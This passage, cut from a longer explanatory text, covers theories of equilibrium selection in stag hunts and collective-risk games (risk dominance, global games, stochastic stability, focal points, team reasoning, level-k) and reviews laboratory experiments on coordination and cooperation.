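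Each hunter therefore stays if his estimate is below 1/2 and leaves if it is above. This is the rule of risk dominance, since staying is worth 1/2 on average when the partner is equally likely to stay or leave. At an estimate of 0.7, both hunters may be certain that the stag is worth more than the hares, and certain that the other knows this, but they still leave. They cannot sustain the equilibrium in which they catch the stag because of what each would do at estimates far from his own.

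The argument works only if the hunters think hares could be worth more than the stag and could also be worth nothing, because the reasoning starts from those extremes. Their doubts must also be about the same thing. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this with a forest where each hunter has a small, separate chance of finding an unusually tempting hare. If that chance is 1 per cent, a hunter can be 99 per cent sure that his partner will hunt the stag, and hunting the stag together remains an equilibrium as long as an ordinary hare is worth less than 0.99.

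The players must also reason through many steps, and they need more steps as the errors get smaller, because each step then lowers the cutoff by less. Van Damme and Carlsson acknowledged that Rousseau's hunters, who hardly gave a thought to the next day, could not do this. Economists have still applied global games widely, for instance to speculative attacks on currencies, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Games* (2024). Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2025) tested global stag hunts in the laboratory in *When less information is good enough*.

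### Rare mistakes

The other argument for risk dominance assumes that players hardly reason at all. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published one version in 1993, and Young (1993) published another in *The Evolution of Conventions*. In Young's model, different people play the same game over and over. Each player knows only part of what earlier players did, chooses the best reply to that, and occasionally makes a mistake. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if, as mistakes become vanishingly rare, the population spends a substantial share of its time there in the long run. Typically only one equilibrium is stochastically stable, and in two-by-two coordination games it is the risk-dominant one.

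A small example shows why. Suppose 20 crews play the conflict game, in which holding back is worthwhile for a crew only if it expects at least two-thirds of the others to do the same. Each day, every crew chooses the best reply to what all the crews did the day before, but with a probability of 1 per cent it does the opposite. Two-thirds is the tipping point, so the crews move towards cooperation if more than that share hold back and towards failure if fewer do.

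If all 20 crews are holding back and six make a mistake on the same day, 14 cooperators remain (70 per cent) and everyone cooperates again the next day. A seventh mistake leaves 13 (65 per cent), and cooperation collapses. If all 20 are taking freely, 14 must hold back by mistake on the same day to restore cooperation. At a 1 per cent error rate, 14 or more mistakes in a day are nearly 200 trillion times less likely than seven or more, so over a long enough period the population spends almost all its time in the failure equilibrium, wherever it started.

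But that period is extremely long. Seven or more crews make mistakes at the same time about once in 1.4 billion days, so a population that starts out cooperating will continue for about four million years on average. With 40 crews, collapse takes 14 mistakes instead of seven, and the average wait is nearly 400 million times longer. Rarer mistakes strengthen the long-run prediction but also lengthen the wait. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines what people do in large populations where anyone may meet anyone.

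Ellison also found that play can reach the long-run equilibrium much sooner if people deal with only a few neighbours. If the 20 crews form a ring and each responds only to the crews on either side, a crew with one cooperating neighbour and one defecting neighbour defects, because a half is less than the two-thirds it needs to cooperate. If two adjacent crews defect by mistake on the same day, they keep each other defecting, and defection spreads by one crew in each direction every day until the whole ring is defecting nine days later. At the same error rate, some adjacent pair makes this mistake together about once in 500 days.

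The result also depends on mistakes being about as likely in one equilibrium as in the other. This assumption may be wrong if people experiment more when things are going badly. Suppose the 20 crews, back in their original arrangement, err 1 per cent of the time while cooperating but try something different 20 per cent of the time while failing. They then escape failure about once in half a million days, far more often than cooperation collapses. Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, reports a general result that, with suitable differences in error rates, any stable state can be the one that survives. His own theory gives more weight to changes that several players make together because they all gain from them. In two-player games, it ranks equilibria first by efficiency and then by risk dominance.

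So very careful players and very careless ones can both end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is some reason to take it seriously. But the two arguments hold only for some kinds of doubt and some kinds of mistake, and they are clearest for games with two players and two actions.

### Larger groups

In a simplified version of the six-player collective-risk game, each player gives either 20 of her 40 units or nothing. The group reaches its target of 120 only if all six give.

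Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if the group misses the target, and *b* the probability that a player assigns to all five others giving. If she gives nothing, the group is sure to miss, so she expects 40(1 − *p*). If she gives, she keeps 20 units for certain when the others all give and with probability 1 − *p* when they don't. Giving is at least as good if

20*b* + 20(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) ≥ 40(1 − *p*)

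which simplifies to *b* ≥ (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a 90 per cent risk, she needs to believe only that there is a 1/9 chance of all five others giving. At a 60 per cent risk, she needs a 2/3 chance.

A 1/9 chance that all five others give is more demanding than it sounds. If she thinks they decide independently, each must be about 64 per cent likely to give, because 0.64 to the power of five is roughly 1/9. At a 60 per cent risk, each must be about 92 per cent likely to give. The next table shows how this requirement grows with the size of the group if the target stays at 20 units per player.

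**How likely each other player must be to give**

| Players in the group | Risk of 90% | Risk of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 82% |
| 6 | 64% | 92% |
| 11 | 80% | 96% |
| 21 | 90% | 98% |

Each player's stakes are the same in every row. Cooperation is harder in a larger group only because more people might fail to cooperate. If the others were certain to act alike, for instance because they all followed the same cue, a player would need only the figure in the top row, however large the group.

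Selection theories also differ on what a player should assume about how other people's choices are connected. Van Damme and Carlsson compared four of these theories on stag hunts with any number of hunters. All four select the same equilibrium for two players, but not for more. The simplified collective-risk game has the same structure as a stag hunt in which everyone must stay, with (1 − *p*)/*p* as the value of the hare, so their formulas apply to it directly.

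**When six players should give, according to four theories**

| Theory | What a player assumes about the other five | Giving is selected if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Güth (1990) | All five act alike, and are equally likely to give or not | 67% |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Each gives independently, with a probability that rises with the risk | 80% |
| Global games | The number who give is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 | 86% |
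| Güth and Kalkofen (1989) | Each gives or not as if tossing a coin | 97% |

At a 60 per cent risk, all four select the failure equilibrium, even though giving would leave everyone better off. At 90 per cent, all but the last select giving. Between 67 and 97 per cent, the selected equilibrium depends on the assumption, and one cannot choose among the assumptions from the payoffs alone. In the global-games version, the critical risk for a group of *n* players is *n*/(*n* + 1), so 100 players should give only if catastrophe is more than 99 per cent likely.

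That severity comes from the need for every hunter to contribute. If the value of the stag hunt instead rises in proportion to the number of hunters who stay, up to 1 when all do, then in a global game six hunters would stay whenever a hare is worth less than about 0.58, and 100 hunters would stay whenever it is worth less than about 0.51. Large groups therefore have trouble cooperating when one defector can undo everyone else's effort, not simply because they are large.

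### Repeated games

The same method gives a stricter condition for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When players choose between Trigger and Always Defect, cooperation is an equilibrium if the weight δ on the next round is at least 0.5. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), whom Dal Bó and colleagues cite, asked when cooperation is also risk dominant.

From the payoffs worked out earlier, a player loses (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) by using Always Defect against Trigger, and 1 by using Trigger against Always Defect. Trigger is risk dominant if the first of these losses is the larger:

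(4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) > 1

This gives 4δ − 2 > 1 − δ, so δ must be above 0.6. At 0.6, the two losses are equal and the basin of Trigger is one half. At 0.55, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but the basin is only about 0.31, so a player should cooperate only if she is at least about 69 per cent sure that the other is playing Trigger. At 0.9, the basin is about 0.94, so she should cooperate even if she thinks the chance of that is only about 6 per cent.

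For any prisoner's dilemma, the critical weight is (*T* − *R* + *P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*). Unlike the condition for equilibrium, it depends on *S*, the payoff from cooperating with a defector. If *S* falls, Trigger remains an equilibrium at the same values of δ, but the expected future must be longer for it to be the safer choice.

### Payoffs without labels

These theories all start from a table of payoffs, as do the more recent alternatives that Silva (2024) describes in *Coordination in stag hunt games*. One alternative adds the two losses that risk dominance compares, and another compares how much each action's payoff varies with what the other player does. Silva's own measure weighs the higher payoff of one equilibrium against the lower risk of the other. In experiments, Dal Bó and colleagues found that the size of the basin of attraction explains some of the variation in people's choices,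 but much of it remains unexplained.

The predictions of these theories depend only on the table, so renaming the game or its actions cannot change them. "The let's-get-9 game" and "the let's-get-7 game" have the same payoffs and the same basin of 1/8, so risk dominance selects the equilibrium with a payoff of 7 in both. Other theorists, beginning with Thomas Schelling, have proposed that labels affect what players expect of one another.

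A label can matter even in the models of rare mistakes, because those models do not explain what people do on the first day. Suppose a friendlier name for the lagoon leads 14 of the 20 crews to hold back at the start, instead of 13. The payoffs and the long-run prediction stay the same, but the crews with the friendlier name can expect about four million years of cooperation before the prediction comes true.

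## Which equilibrium do people reach in experiments?

Experimenters test theories of equilibrium selection by paying people according to a table like the lagoon's and watching what they choose. Most describe the game in neutral terms, labeling the actions "1" and "2" and leaving out any stags or fish. The players sit at computers and cannot talk. Any pattern in their choices should then come from the payoffs, group size and what the players have seen one another do.

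### Stag hunts for two

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran the first experiment on the plain two-player stag hunt in 1992. Two cooperators earned 1,000 points each, a defector earned 800 whatever the other player did, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. Cooperating made sense only for someone at least 80 per cent sure that the other player would cooperate, so cooperation had a basin of attraction of 0.2. Players defected in the great majority of their choices. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, who set out to test the idea, results like this one persuaded many economists that people in such games settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium.

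Researchers pooled the raw data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 participants in 90 sessions and 18 different sets of payoffs. In all of the experiments, players changed partners between rounds and could not communicate. Cooperation was risk dominant in only two of the 18 sets, and in both nearly everyone was cooperating by the eighth round. In the other sets, some sessions reached full cooperation by that round and others reached none. Part of this difference may come from how often the same two people met, since among experiments with a basin of 1/5, cooperation was higher where a pair could expect to play together more often. Nearly three-quarters of the treatments had a basin between 1/5 and 1/3, so the pooled data are thin outside that range.

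So Dal Bó and colleagues ran an experiment of their own, in which each participant played 16 stag hunts at once. In every game, two cooperators earned 90 points each and two defectors earned 60 each. The games differed in what a player earned by defecting on a cooperator (25, 45, 65 or 85) and by cooperating with a defector (10, 20, 30 or 40). One game had the same payoffs as the second lagoon, where, when only one crew took freely, it earned 45 and the other earned 30. Seventy students at Brown University made all 16 choices in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. They were paid for one game in one round, drawn at random.

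**Players cooperating in the last round, with the basin of cooperation in brackets**

| Defecting on a cooperator pays | Lone cooperator gets 40 | Lone cooperator gets 30 | Lone cooperator gets 20 | Lone cooperator gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **85** | 50% (0.20) | 21% (0.14) | 11% (0.11) | 9% (0.09) |
| **65** | 84% (0.56) | 36% (0.45) | 20% (0.38) | 10% (0.33) |
| **45** | 96% (0.69) | 80% (0.60) | 40% (0.53) | 19% (0.47) |
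| **25** | 97% (0.76) | 96% (0.68) | 91% (0.62) | 57% (0.57) |

Cooperation ranged from 39 to 84 per cent in the first round and from 9 to 97 per cent in the last, so much of the difference between the games emerged as players gained experience.

Payoff dominance predicts that everyone will cooperate in all 16 games, but by the last round a majority did so in only seven. Risk dominance better predicts what most people will do, matching the more common action in 14 of the 16 games. But it also predicts an equilibrium in which everyone does the same thing, and many of these games ended far from that. It ranks some games in the wrong order, too. Cooperation is risk dominant in the game with a basin of 0.53 but not in the game with a basin of 0.20, yet only 40 per cent of players cooperated in the first, fewer than in the second.

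The size of the basin is more informative than whether it exceeds one half. A straight line relating basin size to the 16 final percentages accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation among them. The relationship is not quite linear, though. Dal Bó and colleagues found that a larger basin hardly increased cooperation as long as defecting was risk dominant, but increased it steeply once cooperating was risk dominant.

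By the last round, the students also responded nearly twice as strongly to the loss from cooperating with a defector as to the loss from defecting on a cooperator. A change in either loss should affect the size of the basin about equally, since each averages 35 points over the 16 games. The students' stronger response to the first loss may be why half of them cooperated in the game at the top left of the table, where the basin is small but a lone cooperator loses only 20 points.

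An ordinary dislike of risk does not seem to explain the results. In a second version of the experiment, another 70 students earned points that counted as percentage chances of winning $35. With only one prize to win, a player should maximise her chance of getting it, however cautious she is with money. By the last round, cooperation did not differ significantly between the two versions in any of the 16 games.

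Groups playing the same game also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the game at the bottom right of the table, where the basin is 0.57, cooperation rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another, even though the instructions, payoffs and pool of students were the same. Each session had between 16 and 22 participants, so a few people's early choices may have been enough to push cooperation up or down.

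### One game or sixteen

Dal Bó and colleagues then gave 134 other students just one game each. Half played the second lagoon's game, and the other half played the game with payoffs of 65 and 20. Both groups cooperated much more than the students who had faced the same payoffs among 15 other games. The game with payoffs of 65 and 20 has a basin of only 0.38, and cooperation in it had ended at 20 per cent in the original experiment. When students played only this game, cooperation rose with experience to a high level, even though defecting was risk dominant.

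One possible reason is that 16 games are a lot to think about. The economists tested this by adding three intermediate actions to each of the single games, so that each game had five equilibria instead of two. Players behaved much as they had with two actions, so that kind of complexity doesn't seem to matter. But in the first round of the 16-game version, students were more likely to cooperate in a game if the games next to it on the screen had larger basins. By the last round, the estimated effect was not significantly smaller, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

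Changing the context of the game, while leaving its description the same, could raise the share of players who cooperated from a minority to a majority. Experiments with neutral wording therefore don't measure the effect of the payoffs alone.

### When one person can spoil the result

In a two-player stag hunt, a cooperator depends on only one other person. In the best-known experiment on larger groups, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), each player depended on 13 to 15 others, any of whom could lower everyone's earnings. Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times her own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose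 1 earned only 10 cents.

Economists call this the minimum-effort game. It has seven equilibria in which no player randomizes, one for each level that everyone might choose. A player who goes one level lower than the rest saves 10 cents but loses 20, and a player who goes higher pays more and gains nothing.

Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is better for her than choosing 1 only if there is at least an even chance that all of them choose 7. A single partner need only be 50 per cent likely to choose 7, but if there are 15 others who decide independently, each must be more than 95 per cent likely to do so.

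Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that first-round choices were widely scattered. After each round the players learnt the lowest effort in the group, and their own efforts quickly fell. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of them had reached the lowest level. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84 per cent immediately chose 7, the highest level, and 96 per cent did so by the fifth round, which suggests that they had understood the game all along. When effort became costly again, 84 per cent were down to the lowest level within five rounds, even though nearly everyone had just been choosing 7.

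Some of the same people later played the game in pairs, with the same payoffs. Of those who kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached the highest effort level, 7, within seven rounds, while effort drifted without a clear trend among those who changed partners every round. A small group therefore wasn't enough to secure the best equilibrium. Players who keep a partner can also show that they are willing to choose 7 by doing so, and can expect their partner to remember it.

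Crawford explains the contrast by how much deviation each equilibrium can withstand. In a large group where everyone else chooses 7, a single person choosing 1 makes 1 the best choice for all the rest, so practically 100 per cent of the group must choose 7 for high effort to remain worthwhile. When a large population plays in random pairs, one low choice harms only one partner, so high effort can remain worthwhile for most people.

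The following year, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil reported on a game in which pay depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. One careless or fearful player among nine has little effect on a median. With three minor exceptions, the groups settled within ten rounds on the first round's median, without collapsing or improving, even though all the players would have earned more at 7. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why?* that the two games also differed in how severely they penalised a player for deviating from the group. In the median game the penalty rose steeply and could lead to losses, so the median alone may not explain the difference in results.

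Other researchers have reproduced the collapse in the minimum-effort game with the same payoffs and as few as six players. Devetag and Ortmann also list changes that make it less severe. Cooperation increases when experimenters raise the reward for reaching the best equilibrium or lower the cost of effort. Longer games seem to help too, perhaps because a failed attempt in one of many rounds costs little. They conclude from their review that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Their conclusion about the laboratory depends on including games where the safe action is less attractive or the good outcome less fragile. How common failure is outside the laboratory depends on how many real problems resemble the original game, which we can't learn from laboratory results.

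### How far past play carries over

Results from the median game suggest that a group's first few rounds can permanently determine which equilibrium it plays. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, tested whether such a precedent survives a change in the payoffs. They put 140 students at the University of Pittsburgh into 14 groups of ten and paired them at random within their group each round. After each round, the sequence had a five-in-six chance of continuing. Two cooperators earned 20 each, two defectors earned 10 each, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. After about 30 rounds, they changed only the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, and about 30 rounds later they changed it back.

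Each round was a prisoner's dilemma when that payoff was above 20 and a stag hunt when it was below 20. In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation was still an equilibrium of the repeated game, even among people who kept changing partners. If everyone who meets a defector starts defecting too, defection spreads through the group and eventually lowers the payoff of the person who began it.

In six of the groups, the payoff switched between 30 (the dilemma) and 10 (the stag hunt). Three of these began with the dilemma and cooperated in 11 per cent of their choices. Ninety per cent cooperated in the first round after the payoff fell to 10, and nearly everyone kept cooperating. The other three groups began with the stag hunt, where they cooperated 99 per cent of the time. After the switch to the dilemma, only 40 per cent cooperated in the first round, and the cooperation rate over the whole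 stage was 7 per cent.

Expectations changed just as abruptly. Most players had defected in the first stage, yet before the first round of the stag hunt, players said they expected almost nine in ten of the others to cooperate. A change in payoffs could therefore override what they had learned about each other over about 30 rounds.

In the remaining eight groups the payoff switched between 25 and 15, which gives cooperation in the stag hunt a basin of 1/3. Six of the groups cooperated in at least 70 per cent of their stag-hunt choices, and two hardly cooperated. One of these two had started with the dilemma, so it might have carried the habit of defection into the stag hunt, but the other had started with the stag hunt and had no such habit to carry over. No group carried full cooperation from the stag hunt into the dilemma.

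Only one of the ten members of the first failing group cooperated in the first round of the experiment, compared with four to seven in the other three groups that started in the same way. This is another reason to doubt that the group was following a precedent. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli notes that lasting differences between groups can look like the influence of history. A group with many cautious members may fail in every round because they are always cautious, not because the group failed in the round before.

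Duffy and Fehr also describe experiments by others in which precedents did carry over. In Knez and Camerer's experiment, groups that had reached high effort in a minimum-effort game cooperated more in a later prisoner's dilemma. Whether a precedent carries over may depend on how clearly players can see that the situation has changed. Duffy and Fehr announced beforehand that the payoffs might change, and showed one payoff table in red and the other in black, so everyone had reason to think that everyone else would start afresh. In the median game nothing changed between rounds, so players had an obvious reason to expect the next result to be like the last.

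### Repeated dilemmas

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) surveyed experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, using data from 15 papers. According to Dal Bó and colleagues' summary of the results, the rate of cooperation in the first round depends on the basin of Trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects. When Always Defect is risk dominant, few people start by cooperating, and the size of the basin makes little difference. When Trigger is risk dominant, cooperation rises with the size of its basin. This pattern is similar to that in the 16-game experiment. It also means people often don't try to cooperate in repeated games where cooperation is an equilibrium but a precarious one.

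*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (2025), by Martínez-Martínez and Normann, examines how the number of players affects repeated dilemmas, using groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In the main version, each player earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6, and other payoffs depended on the share of the other players who cooperated. These figures were the same for every group size, so cooperation needed the same weight on the future to be an equilibrium. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. A game could end at any time and lasted a minute on average. Each person played 21 games in groups of varying size.

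Cooperation fell steadily as group size increased, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as the session went on. Larger groups did not, and their members hardly ever all cooperated at once.

Strategic uncertainty predicts the direction of this effect but not the levels of cooperation. By the paper's formula, a player in a pair should choose Trigger over Always Defect if she thinks her partner is at least 0.2 per cent likely to choose Trigger too. In a group of nine, she should do so if she thinks each of the others is at least 45 per cent likely to. That threshold is below one half, so cooperation is risk dominant even in the largest groups, but people in those groups mostly defected.

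The formula treats a tenth of a second as one round, because the software recorded choices at that interval. People can't react that quickly. If they need a full second, the requirement in a group of nine rises to about 60 per cent, and defecting becomes risk dominant. The slower reaction would help explain why the large groups failed. It wouldn't explain why pairs cooperated only a little over half the time, because their requirement would still be under 2 per cent.

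Martínez-Martínez and Normann also tried payoffs that made defection more tempting or lone cooperation more costly. Cooperation was then lower overall, and adding players reduced it by less. In another version, players used a slider to choose any level of cooperation from none to full. This greatly reduced cooperation, even though it let a wary player begin with a small concession. The economists suggest that partial cooperation led to escalating conflict. They ran only three sessions of each version, with at most 24 people in each, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall decline.

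### Shared resources and targets

Walker, Gardner and Ostrom ran the eight-player commons game that Falk and colleagues later analysed, in which the only equilibrium for selfish players is to take 64 units in total. In their baseline experiments, the players could neither talk nor fine one another. The group total in the final rounds was mostly close to 64, even though everyone would have earned more if the group had taken only 36.

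Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran the six-player collective-risk game described earlier, using euros for the 40 units and the target of 120. At a risk of 10 per cent, where selfish players have no cooperative equilibrium, none of the groups reached the target. At a risk of 90 per cent, where they do have one, half the groups reached it.

The experiment's wording was not entirely neutral. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that the money from successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, which gave people who cared about the climate an extra reason to give. This makes the failures at 90 per cent more striking.

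Players in Milinski's game knew the target, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that cooperation can collapse when nobody knows it. They put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid each of the ten players 5 cents, but each player lost €15 if the group bought too few to reach the target.

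When the target is known to be 150, there are two symmetric equilibria, one in which everyone buys 15 chips and one in which nobody buys any. In the first, each player spends €6. A player who bought none would save the €6 but lose €15 because the group would miss the target, as well as the 75 cents she would have got back from her 15 chips. In the second, a player can't reach the target alone, and even a cheap chip costs her more than the 5 cents she gets back.

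Now suppose that the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. The cooperative equilibrium then disappears, as the following steps show:

1. Each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, on top of the usual 5.
2. A €1 chip is therefore worth only 20 cents to the person who buys it, though it is worth €2 to the group. A selfish player won't buy one.
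3. The group has only 100 cheap chips. If it buys them all and no others, disaster is still certain.
4. A player who then buys one chip fewer saves 10 cents and gives up 5. The same is true at any lower total, so in equilibrium nobody buys anything.

Eight of ten groups reached the target when they knew both the target and the size of the loss, and all ten did when they knew only the target. When the target was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding disaster. The other four faced at least an 80 per cent risk of disaster, and all four suffered it. Groups with an uncertain target still bought nearly 80 chips on average, whereas selfish players would have bought none. Their members' most common choice was to buy exactly the ten cheap chips.

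Players in this experiment could announce non-binding proposals and pledges before buying. This probably helped the groups with a known target, so their 18 successes in 20 are not directly comparable with the results of Milinski's silent groups. It also makes poor communication a less plausible explanation for the collapse under uncertainty, where players pledged nearly 16 chips each on average and gave about half of that.

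Groups can cooperate even when some uncertainty remains. In a later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when the range of possible targets is narrower than a certain width and fail when it is wider. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, that width would be about 16 chips, because a single chip then lowers the risk by enough to be worth €1 to its buyer. They report that behaviour in the laboratory did change sharply around this width. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* also concludes from theory and experiments that uncertainty about a threshold impedes collective action.

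### What predicts the outcome, and how well

The most reliable predictor of whether groups cooperate is whether the game has a cooperative equilibrium for selfish players. Where it does not, as in the baseline commons, at a 10 per cent risk or with a very uncertain target, groups nearly always failed to secure the resource. Players sometimes showed restraint or generosity, but far less than was needed. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium is a much weaker predictor in repeated games, where cooperation can be an equilibrium and still be risky.

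When both equilibria exist, cooperation is more common if its basin is large and if few people can spoil it. But basin size alone doesn't predict how much people will cooperate. Cooperation had a basin of 1/3 both in one of Dal Bó's 16 games, where 10 per cent of players were cooperating by the end, and in the harder of Duffy and Fehr's two stag hunts, where average cooperation was about two-thirds. Duffy and Fehr's players saw one game at a time and kept meeting members of the same group of ten, and both conditions seem to favour cooperation. Nobody has worked out how much each should add, so a forecast for a new setting has to rely on an experiment that closely resembles it.

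Early choices help predict which equilibrium a group will reach. In the median game, a group's first median predicted where it would settle. Duffy and Fehr found that players' initial willingness to cooperate, and how often they met cooperators early on, strongly influenced what they came to expect. These findings are of limited use for predicting the outcome before play begins, because the first choices can't be inferred from the payoffs.

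Payoffs leave little unexplained at the extremes. After some experience, hardly anyone cooperates with a stranger at a basin of 0.1, and nearly everyone does at 0.7. In between, the payoffs may predict the average of many groups fairly well but barely help predict what any one group will do. Two sessions of the same game, at a basin of 0.57, ended with cooperation above 90 per cent in one and below 20 per cent in the other. Players in that range need some reason besides the payoffs to expect cooperation or defection from each other, and a small difference in their initial expectations could decide which equilibrium they reach.

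## Can a focal point or a conversation bring about cooperation?

Players who can't tell from the payoffs what to expect of each other may both notice that one option stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. Each player chooses it mainly because they expect the other to choose it, and expect the other to expect the same of them. Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

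Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested the idea under controlled conditions. One group answered questions such as "Name any flower" however they liked. Another group answered the same questions, but each person tried to give the same answer as an anonymous partner in the room. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, gives the results for four of the questions.

**The most common answers**

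| Question | Answering freely | Trying to match a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) |
| Any year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| Any colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| Any positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |

Two people drawn at random from the first group would name the same year at most 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 39 per cent in the second group. The people trying to match seem to have looked for an answer that both partners could single out. Just naming their own favourites, or what they took to be other people's, would have led them to blue and 7.

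The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected in 1989 that this is not a rational way to choose. Red stands out, but that gives me no reason to choose it unless you will choose it too. You are in the same position, so neither of us ever arrives at a reason. Geurts replies that this standard of rationality is too strict. Real people stop reasoning at some point, and it makes sense for them to take that into account when predicting each other.

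### When players prefer different outcomes

In these matching games, the players don't care which answer they agree on. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) examined what happens when they care slightly. In an unpaid pilot, people were asked to imagine playing with a random University of Chicago student. Each player would go to either the famous Sears Tower or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When meeting at either place was worth 100 to both, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower, so two random players would have met 82 per cent of the time. In another version, meeting at the Sears Tower was worth 100 to one player and 101 to the other, and the reverse at the AT&T Building. Only about 60 per cent then chose the Sears Tower, and the chance of meeting fell to 52 per cent, hardly better than tossing coins.

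They then paid people to play a similar game with the options "X" and "Y", where X was the more salient label. Players who failed to match earned nothing. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey by Crawford and two colleagues, reports the players' choices, and the last column below is derived from them.

**Choosing between X and Y**

| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Chance of a match |
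|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| 5, 5.1 | 5.1, 5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

With a payoff difference of only 2 per cent, players coordinated less often than they would have by tossing coins, because most chose the option that the other player preferred. When the difference was larger, most chose the option they preferred themselves, which also led them to miscoordinate. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the salient label when the payoffs were symmetric, but not when they were asymmetric.

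The difficulty comes from the conflict of interest. If one player earned 8 and the other 5 wherever they met, their payoffs would be unequal but they would have no reason to disagree about where to meet. In *The Pizza Night Game*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) separated conflict of interest from unequal payoffs in a bargaining experiment without communication. They found that unequal payoffs did not stop players from using labels successfully.

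This is more encouraging for a simple stag hunt, where both players prefer the cooperative equilibrium, than for a commons where users agree that someone should cut back but disagree about who.

### Three explanations, and what they predict for a stag hunt

The British economist Michael Bacharach proposed variable frame theory, in which a player can choose only among options that the frame brings to mind. Suppose two people have to pick the same block out of ten. Two of the blocks are red, which everyone notices. One of the others has an unusual grain, which each player notices with probability *v*. A player who hasn't noticed the grain does best to pick a red block, which gives her an even chance of matching someone who does the same. If everyone who notices the grain picks that block, each of them has a chance *v* of matching, so this plan is better than everyone picking red only if *v*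 is above 1/2. A good focal point therefore has to be distinctive enough to single out one option and obvious enough for the other player to notice.

In a stag hunt, the experimenter lists both actions, so everyone is aware of them. According to variable frame theory, a frame could still help by bringing to mind a description that fits only one of them, such as "the choice that is best for us both". To explain why players would act on that description, Bacharach added team reasoning, which Robert Sugden and others also developed. Someone who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will probably do?" She works out which combination of choices is best for the team and does her part. In a stag hunt her part is to cooperate, however small cooperation's basin of attraction is. Two team reasoners would also cooperate in the lagoon's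 prisoner's dilemma, by each sending one boat.

Sugden limits the theory to people who recognise one another as a team. A name such as "Community Game" might encourage them to do so, whereas strangers choosing between "1" and "2" have little reason to. Players may also doubt that the other person is reasoning as a team member. Take the stag hunt that Dufwenberg and colleagues called "the let's-get-9 game", in which two cooperators get 9 each, two defectors 7 each, a lone defector 8 and a lone cooperator nothing. Suppose that each player reasons as a team member with probability ω and otherwise defects, and that the team wants the highest expected total. If team members defect, the total is always 14. If they cooperate, the expected total is

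18ω² + 16ω(1 − ω) + 14(1 − ω)² = 14 − 12ω + 16ω²

which exceeds 14 only if ω is above 3/4. A team reasoner can therefore cooperate with somewhat less confidence than a selfish player, who needs to be seven-eighths sure of the other.

In level-k reasoning, a level-1 player gives the best reply to someone who chooses without thinking strategically, a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. If the non-strategic person chooses by coin toss, a level-1 player in the let's-get-9 game expects 4.5 from cooperating and 7.5 from defecting, so she defects. A level-2 player expects that and defects too, as does everyone at a higher level. Under the same coin-toss assumption, level-k players choose the risk-dominant action in any two-player stag hunt.

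Level-k theorists explain why labels matter by letting the simple guess favour options that stand out. In the let's-get-9 game, a new name that raised this guess from 50 to 80 per cent would change nothing, but one that raised it to 90 per cent would lead level-1 players, and therefore all higher levels, to cooperate.

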